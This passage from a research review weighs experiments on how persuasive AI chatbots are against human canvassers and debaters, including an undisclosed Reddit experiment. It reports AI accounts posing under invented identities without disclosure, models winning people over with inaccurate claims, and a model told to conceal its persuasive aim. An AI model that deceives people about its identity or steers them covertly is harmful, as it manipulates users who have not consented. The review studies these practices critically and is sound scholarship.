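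The persuadees' ratings fit this explanation. When the researchers restricted the model, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned both fell by about 11.8 points. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell less, by 6.8 and 6.4 points, and people rated it 7.5 points more human.

The average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, also explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 conditions. The relationship was just as strong among the human groups alone and among the models alone, although each of these comparisons uses only a few averages. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between humans and unrestricted models was no longer significant (humans were 0.9 points behind, with an interval from 3.0 behind to 1.1 ahead). When the restricted model was included, humans were 1.4 points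 ahead, which was also not significant.

These results do not isolate the effect of making fewer claims, because the restriction also made the model write shorter messages and reply more slowly. Its messages became about 81% shorter while its claims fell by about 68%, so it must have lost much of its explanation and detail too. Someone who waits a minute and a half for 55 words may lose interest, and a long, instant reply may leave less time to think of an objection. The shorter messages or slower replies could therefore have made the model less persuasive even if the number of claims did not matter.

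When Hackenburg and colleagues included both the number of claims and the number of words in one analysis, the number of claims had the stronger association with persuasion. That favours their explanation, but the two rise together, and neither was randomly assigned. A better experiment would vary the model's speed and the length of its messages independently, and give some participants long, quick messages with few facts.

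Even if the number of claims is the cause, it could work in several ways. Each claim may persuade a little. More claims also give a person a better chance of meeting the one argument that matters to them. Or people may take a long list of reasons as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. The experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities.

The results on accuracy make the last possibility worrying. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation between conditions, less than the total number of claims did. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Persuadees also seemed unable to tell when a persuader was unreliable, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their suspicion that the persuader had lied or made things up. This fits the earlier British evidence that a model can persuade with many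 claims, whether or not they are true. These results do not show that the models won by being less accurate than people, because some were more accurate than the human groups and others much less.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the explanation from the quiz experiment, that models persuade by writing with more conviction. In their conversations, the models used fewer strengthening words, such as "absolutely", and fewer hedges than the human persuaders. Adjusting for these words did not reduce the models' lead. Conviction may have helped Claude in the quiz, where many partners had to guess, but it cannot be a general reason why models persuade better than people.

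### Why the early average and the later lead can both hold

The meta-analysis found an average difference close to zero between models and human persuaders, but a year later models beat champion debaters. Chance does not explain this difference well. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the models' leads of 4.6 to 8.2 points would correspond to standardized effects of 0.15 to 0.27, all above the upper end of the meta-analysis's interval. Nor does the skill of the human persuaders explain it, since most of those in the earlier experiments were members of the public.

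Better models are probably part of the explanation. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the teacher's video and beat the human persuaders in the quiz, so the same generation of model could produce either result. In the British experiments, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an average effect of about 8.5 points, more than the canvassers' 6.9 points in 2026. This comparison is rough because the issues and conversations differed, but it suggests that models may have been able to beat skilled people before anyone tested it.

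The amount that each side could write accounts for more of the pattern.

| Comparison | Amount from the model | Amount from the humans | More persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy messages by Bai and colleagues | About 200 words | About 200 words | No clear difference |
| GPT-4 debates without personal data | One or two sentences per stage | More than GPT-4 | No clear difference |
| Teacher's video | 258 words | Three minutes of speech | No clear difference |
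| Campaign advertisements, 2025 | 281 words | 30 to 60 seconds of video | Advertisements, slightly |
| Quiz | About 70 words per question | About 14 words per question | Model |
| Debaters, unrestricted model | 294 words per message | 54 words per message | Model |
| Coached debaters, restricted model | 55 words per message | 59 words per message | No clear difference |

The model was more persuasive than the humans only when it could write several times as much as they did. In most of the early experiments, researchers held both sides to the same length or told the model to be brief. That was a sensible way to compare the quality of the arguments, but it removed the model's advantage in length, which later proved important.

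The pattern has exceptions. GPT-4 with personal data beat human opponents although it wrote less than they did. An advertisement of under a minute usually contains far fewer than 281 words, yet the advertisements were at least as persuasive as the chatbot, perhaps because pictures and a real speaker also persuade. These experiments also differed in their prompts, topics and measures, so the table shows only that the older results are compatible with the explanation.

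The models' instructions probably matter as well. Hackenburg and colleagues gave every model the information prompt in their policy experiments, while the chatbots in the 2025 video comparison were instructed to build rapport, which left fewer words for facts.

### How fair the contest was

The canvassers and debaters had learned to persuade by speaking, but the experiment made them type. Text removes a speaker's voice, face and presence, which might help a person much more than they would help a model. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two earlier findings that suggest the difference may be small. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But neither finding comes from a contest between people and a model, so the model's lead has so far been shown only in text.

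Typing also limits how much a person can say. The average debater's message was 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, including time to read and think. Someone speaking can easily say four times as much. If the model leads because it gives more information, a spoken conversation should narrow the gap, because a person could make more claims and a model would have to finish saying each sentence before the listener had heard it.

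Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or begin typing while the other person was writing. The researchers had good reason to disable pasting, since participants might have sent text from a chatbot. Salvi and colleagues had to discard 20 debates because people had clearly used a language model or copied their text. But the rule matters a lot if the model wins through quantity. A canvasser who chats with voters online could keep a file of good paragraphs and send one in seconds, while the debaters had to retype research they had already done. An experiment that let people paste only from notes the researchers had checked beforehand could show how much of the model's lead would remain.

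The choice of topics favoured the humans, but perhaps only a little. The debaters selected issues they expected to argue well, and had time to look up evidence. That helps most if they have information the model lacks. On a well-known policy question, the model can probably produce at once the facts that a debater finds in a week.

The model had an advantage because researchers had already tested its prompt against others on real people. The debaters had to rely on their own judgement until the coaching began, and success in debating competitions depends on convincing judges, who may value different things from the public. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. The model beat them by 6.0 points (4.4 to 7.6). Coaching partly tested whether their choice of method explained the gap, and the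 debaters remained 4.1 points behind after it.

All these conversations were also between strangers. A recommendation from a friend or doctor carries weight because of what the listener already knows about that person, so a model that is more persuasive than a stranger might still be less persuasive than someone the listener knows. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that other professionals, such as experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, might do better than the people they tested.

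Whether it is fair to let the model write 294 words in under a second depends on the purpose of the comparison. A campaign choosing between canvassers and a chatbot for its online conversations has no reason to slow the chatbot down, so the relevant result is the lead of about six points. The restricted model is a better test of whether models have found better arguments than people or read their listeners more shrewdly. It had the same facts and the same prompt, and it did no better than a coached debater.

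## Duration, behaviour and settings outside the survey

Nearly all the effects described so far come from ratings that people gave within minutes of a conversation they were paid to have. A ten-point shift helps a campaign much less if it fades before the election, if nobody acts on it, or if few voters would agree to the conversation.

### How long the effects last

To measure persistence, researchers invite participants, including the control group, back weeks or months later and ask the same questions again.

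In the first of their 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes again one month after the conversations with GPT-4o. In the two sets of conversations, 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that, for election candidates, roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month. Chen and colleagues resurveyed 3,412 of their 5,198 participants five weeks after the conversation with Claude or the teacher's video about college fees. Walter's *Using AI persuasion to reduce political polarization* reports that a chatbot reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, with effects that lasted a month.

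In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had taken part in their contests between models and human persuaders. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their issues again five to ten months after the conversation (median ten months).

| Persuader and topic | Time since conversation | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
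| GPT-4o, British political issues | 1 month | – | – | 36% and 42% |
| Models, election candidates | Over 1 month | – | – | About a third |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, college fees | 5 weeks | 0.363 steps | 0.206 steps | 57% |
| Teacher's video, college fees | 5 weeks | 0.349 steps | 0.196 steps | 56% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, conspiracy beliefs | 2 months | 16.8 points | No significant rebound | Most or all |
| Models, British policies | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
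| Human persuaders, British policies | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

The share of the effect that remains depends partly on how it is measured. Chen and colleagues' 57% is based on the average of three questions on a five-step scale. When they counted only whether people supported the lower fees, the effect fell over time from about 13 percentage points to about 5. That leaves 38%, which is close to the British figures.

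Most of the loss seems to happen early. If 39% of an effect survived each month, less than 0.01% would be left after ten months, whereas 14% of the models' effect remained. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different experiments with different models, but it suggests that many people return to their earlier opinion within weeks while a few keep the new one.

The remaining effect of 1.9 points has a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.3, so anything from 3% to 26% of the original effect may have lasted. For the human persuaders, the interval is −1.1 to 1.9 points, so their remaining effect could be zero, or as large a share of their original effect as the models' was. The difference between models and human persuaders is estimated more precisely, at 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4), compared with 5.6 points immediately after the conversation.

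Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect the models' effects to fade faster, because long, instant messages leave people little time to think of objections, and earlier research suggests that opinions formed with less thought are less stable. They saw no sign of faster fading, but with intervals this wide they could easily have missed it.

The follow-up was not preregistered, but it used the preregistered analysis with only the outcome changed. Participants returned at similar rates from the AI and human conditions, and the models still outperformed the humans after several corrections for participants who did not return.

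The effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted much better, at least for two months. Perhaps people who learn why a piece of evidence is wrong permanently lose a reason for the belief, while people who hear good arguments for a tax soon hear arguments against it. But the comparison is inexact, because the political follow-ups were at one month and ten months, and nobody has yet reported whether the debunked beliefs stayed low for ten months.

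### Whether participants only say what researchers want to hear

After spending 14 minutes with a chatbot that argues for a policy, participants can guess what the researchers hope to find and may raise their rating of the policy out of politeness. An active control does not remove this tendency.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that polite or inattentive answers can hardly explain an effect that lasts for months. A participant who was only being polite would have to remember ten months later which side the chatbot had taken, and still want to please. This is a good argument that the remaining 1.9 points were real persuasion, but it doesn't show how much of the other 11 points was, because politeness and persuasion would both fade. If 5 of the original 12.9 points were politeness, the persuasive effect would have been 7.9 points, and 24% of it would have survived rather than 14%.

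The argument is stronger for the one-month results, where more of the effect remained. However, some people may also remember their last answer after a month and repeat it to be consistent. The argument is strongest for conspiracy beliefs, because the reduction in belief hardly faded over two months.

Other experiments provide evidence that does not depend on memory. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its effect, when it should have increased the effect if people mainly wanted to give the expected answer. That motive also cannot easily explain why models moved people 4.2 points more when unrestricted than at human speed, since participants could guess the expected answer equally well in both cases. Wanting to give the expected answer may inflate the effects somewhat, but it is unlikely to account for most of them.

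### Signing real petitions

Participants can raise a rating without giving anything up, but signing a petition with a real name and email address requires a little more of them and produces something a campaign can use. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured such actions in two preregistered experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults.

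The software assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A model then tried to persuade the participant to sign, with instructions not to reveal that aim, while the control group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling. Conversations averaged about seven minutes. To sign, participants had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

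| Outcome | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Share of own bonus donated to the organisation | +4.9 percentage points | – |
| Kept charity money with the organisation instead of switching it | +11.3 percentage points | – |
| Gave a 25p charity allocation to the organisation | – | +6.1 percentage points |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised 3p each | +2.3 clicks | – |

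The effects on signing are large and held up across petitions. The effect on donations was about 8p per person. The result for the clicking task is doubtful because it is no longer statistically significant without the child poverty petition. The second experiment, in 2026, used other models, other prompts and some new petitions, so its larger effect on signing does not show a trend.

The smaller effect on signing in the Google DeepMind study is not comparable, because its control group had read one-sided arguments.

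### Why attitudes and actions came apart

The researchers also tested whether the conditions that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between a condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation was significant.

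These correlations are very imprecise because there are so few conditions. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.5 to 0.55 and −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. Chance errors in each condition's estimate also push a correlation towards zero. The correlations compare conditions rather than individual people, so they do not show that participants who changed their minds failed to sign.

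The results for the information prompt are more convincing. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it did no better at producing signatures (12 percentage points against 13). Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the same comparison for the second experiment, in which the prompt was again among the best at changing attitudes but was the worst of the eight at producing signatures, with an effect of 16.2 percentage points.

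The most effective strategy for getting people to sign let the model combine all the others (23.7 points). Helping people plan when and how they would act was second (21.2 points), and leading them through a series of growing commitments was third (20.6 points). Even the least effective strategy had about two thirds of the effect of the best, so a campaign that wanted signatures would gain more from getting more people to talk to the model than from choosing the right technique.

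The split may arise partly because the two outcomes involve different people. Attitudes changed mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. The researchers checked whether this was only because supporters had little room to move up the scale, and concluded that it was not. The result fits the distinction political scientists draw between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters, although this analysis was exploratory.

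It also limits what the attitude experiments can show about elections. If a model's main effect on behaviour is to make existing supporters act, a study that measures only changes of opinion will miss much of that effect. The prompt that changes ratings the most may also not be the one that gets people to vote. However, none of these experiments measured voting, which takes more effort than filling in a form at the end of a survey.

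### A contest for donations

In their last contest between a model and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete against 18 professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had collected £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Each of 2,888 participants talked with Claude, with a canvasser, or with a model about a neutral topic, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

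The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a method that had worked well in the petition research. Compared with the control group, Claude raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21p per person. The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6), or about 7p per person.

The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers. Even if each of these additional donors had given the whole pound, they would account for only 6 points of the 14.7-point gap between Claude and the canvassers, so the rest must have come from larger gifts.

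Participants also rated Claude higher on all seven mechanisms that the researchers thought might increase giving, including emotion, regret and concrete plans. These ratings are weak evidence of which mechanism increased giving, since people who have just given money may rate everything about the conversation highly.

About four and a half months later, returning participants received another £1 and could again give some of it to the charity. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. The gap between Claude and the canvassers was 1.4 points (interval −2.2 to 5.0). The lack of a detectable later effect matters less for a charity than it would for a candidate, because the charity keeps the money from the first conversation, whereas a change in a voter's opinion doesn't help the candidate if it fades before election day.

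The experiment's finances were also very different from those of real fundraising. The firm's real donors had given £36.50 each on average, while participants were deciding what to do with £1 they had just received. Participants earned about £12 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost the researchers about £2, and it raised an extra 21p for the charity. Using Claude to raise money would be profitable only if people talked to it without being paid or gave much more.

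### Who would have the conversation

The same problem affects political campaigns. Chen and colleagues separate persuasion into two steps: a person must first receive a message and then accept it. Almost every experiment measures only the second step. The effect on a population is roughly

effect on everyone = share who have the conversation × effect on those who do

Chen and colleagues estimated what share of people would talk with a chatbot when invited by paying for advertisements on Meta's platforms. One version offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If that share applied to the models in the 2026 contests, an immediate effect of 12.9 points among those who chatted would become an average of 0.11 points among those who saw the advertisement. After ten months, the average would be less than 0.02 points.

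They then calculated the cost of each additional supporter of lower college fees, assuming the 5-point effect that remained after about a month:

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, unpaid chat | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 for a chat | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
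| Chat with paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |

On these figures, the chatbot is cheaper than the video but harder to scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so reaching all of them would produce 5,500 additional supporters. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would produce an estimated 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters.

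The chatbot's cost advantage depends almost entirely on how much of the video's effect is assumed to survive outside a survey, where people can look away. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this share. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses the lowest, 1%, which puts the video's cost at about $100 per persuaded person. With 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded person, far less than any of the chatbots. The researchers made no such reduction for the chatbot, although they noticed that people who arrived through Meta engaged with it less than those on Prolific. Even if the video cost $100 per persuaded person, the chatbot would lose its advantage if its effect outside the survey were less than about half to three quarters of its effect in the survey.

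The two Meta estimates also count every conversation in which the person wrote at least one message. The typical participant in the experiment that supplied the 5-point effect wrote four messages. Counting only conversations with two or more messages raises the cost of the paid version from $53 to about $73 per persuaded person.

In August 2025, newer chatbots raised immediate support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with about 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the same share of the effect lasted, the cost per persuaded person would fall by about a third, though a more persuasive model would not make people more likely to click on the advertisement.

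Some persuaders would not need to recruit anybody. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, so a company that instructed its own assistant to favour one side would already have an audience. Campaigns can also text voters, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some now use AI to answer the replies. The 0.9% figure does not apply to such persuaders. But the effects measured in conversations with paid participants may not apply either, because a person who asks an assistant for a recipe has not agreed to discuss tax policy for ten minutes.

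### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". Unlike the Meta advertisements, the forum offers a large audience that has already asked for arguments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used it to test language models on people who did not know they were in an experiment.

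*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract, describes the method. A model first filtered out posts that required knowledge of recent events. The software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o they had trained on earlier comments that won deltas.

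For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked the best through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content. It was posted, usually after about 15 minutes, from an account that gave no sign of being automated.

| Source of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
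| Models, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Model trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment ended, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments. The moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. The AI Incident Database has a copy of their announcement under the title *META* (2025).

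The moderators' main objection was that nobody had consented. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and they said they would have refused permission if asked. They also objected to the profiling of users and to the models' invented identities, which included a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. They added that the ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

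The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the experiment, saying that disclosure would have made it unfeasible, that they had read every comment before posting it, and that the topic was important enough to justify the breach. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on unwitting people. However, that method cannot show how the person who wrote a post would have responded to a model's argument.

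The university's ethics commission issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and promised stricter checks. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the commission initially opposed suppressing the results, arguing that the project gave important insights at minimal risk, and that the university stood by its approval. Reddit then announced that it was considering legal action. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating, according to *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

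### What the Reddit results can support

The extended abstract describes the models as surpassing all known benchmarks of human persuasiveness. The evidence for this is weak because the researchers randomly assigned posts among three kinds of model, not between models and people. The 2.7% is the success rate of ordinary comments on the forum, including hasty ones, whereas the models replied only to posts that had passed the filter and posted the best of 16 drafts. The researchers adjusted for how quickly each comment appeared, but not for all the other differences.

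The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the rest later disappeared. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the models' reported success rates are too high.

A delta also differs from a change on a rating scale. It is a public gesture that a poster may make out of courtesy or to concede a small point, and posters on this forum have said in advance that they are open to persuasion. So the 18.0% is not comparable with a persuasive effect of 12.9 points, and it does not show what would happen among people who had not asked for a debate.

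The invented identities also make the results harder to interpret, because a reader persuaded by an account posing as a rape survivor may have been responding to the supposed experience rather than to the argument. *How Far Did They Go?* examines how the accounts used identity to claim authority, but this analysis cannot show how many deltas they would have won without the invented identities.

The comparison between the three kinds of model is sounder because the researchers randomised it. The success rate was only 1.2 percentage points higher with personal data. If the groups were about equal in size, the confidence interval runs from roughly −7 to 10 points, so the experiment can't show whether profiling made any difference, though it was one of the experiment's most criticised features.

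The researchers also report that no user suspected AI, which is some evidence that such accounts can pass unnoticed in a forum. However, Reddit had removed several of the accounts for breaking its terms before the moderators' announcement.

### An openly labelled account on YouTube

*Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a smaller trial of an AI system that checks the claims in YouTube videos and posts comments to challenge them. Its account stated that it was an AI agent. The system commented on videos about diet culture and the "manosphere", a group of online communities concerned with masculinity and often hostile to feminism.

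YouTube removed many of the early comments, probably as spam. The researchers suspect that the links or the open admission of being a bot triggered its filters. Some later comments got no replies, while others started real debates. One user replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis, and the researchers think it highly likely that the bot label put some people off. Likes and replies show that people read the comments, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

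The two trials suggest that on YouTube, an AI label may stop people from reading a comment or stop the platform from showing it. The survey experiments cannot measure this effect because their participants have to read the message even when it is labelled.

Researchers could study persuasion on a forum openly, by recruiting users who agree to take part knowing that some accounts they meet over the next few months may be models. They could randomly choose which of these users receive the models' replies, and later survey everyone, including those who ignored the replies. Volunteers might be more suspicious than ordinary users, so the study could underestimate the effect.
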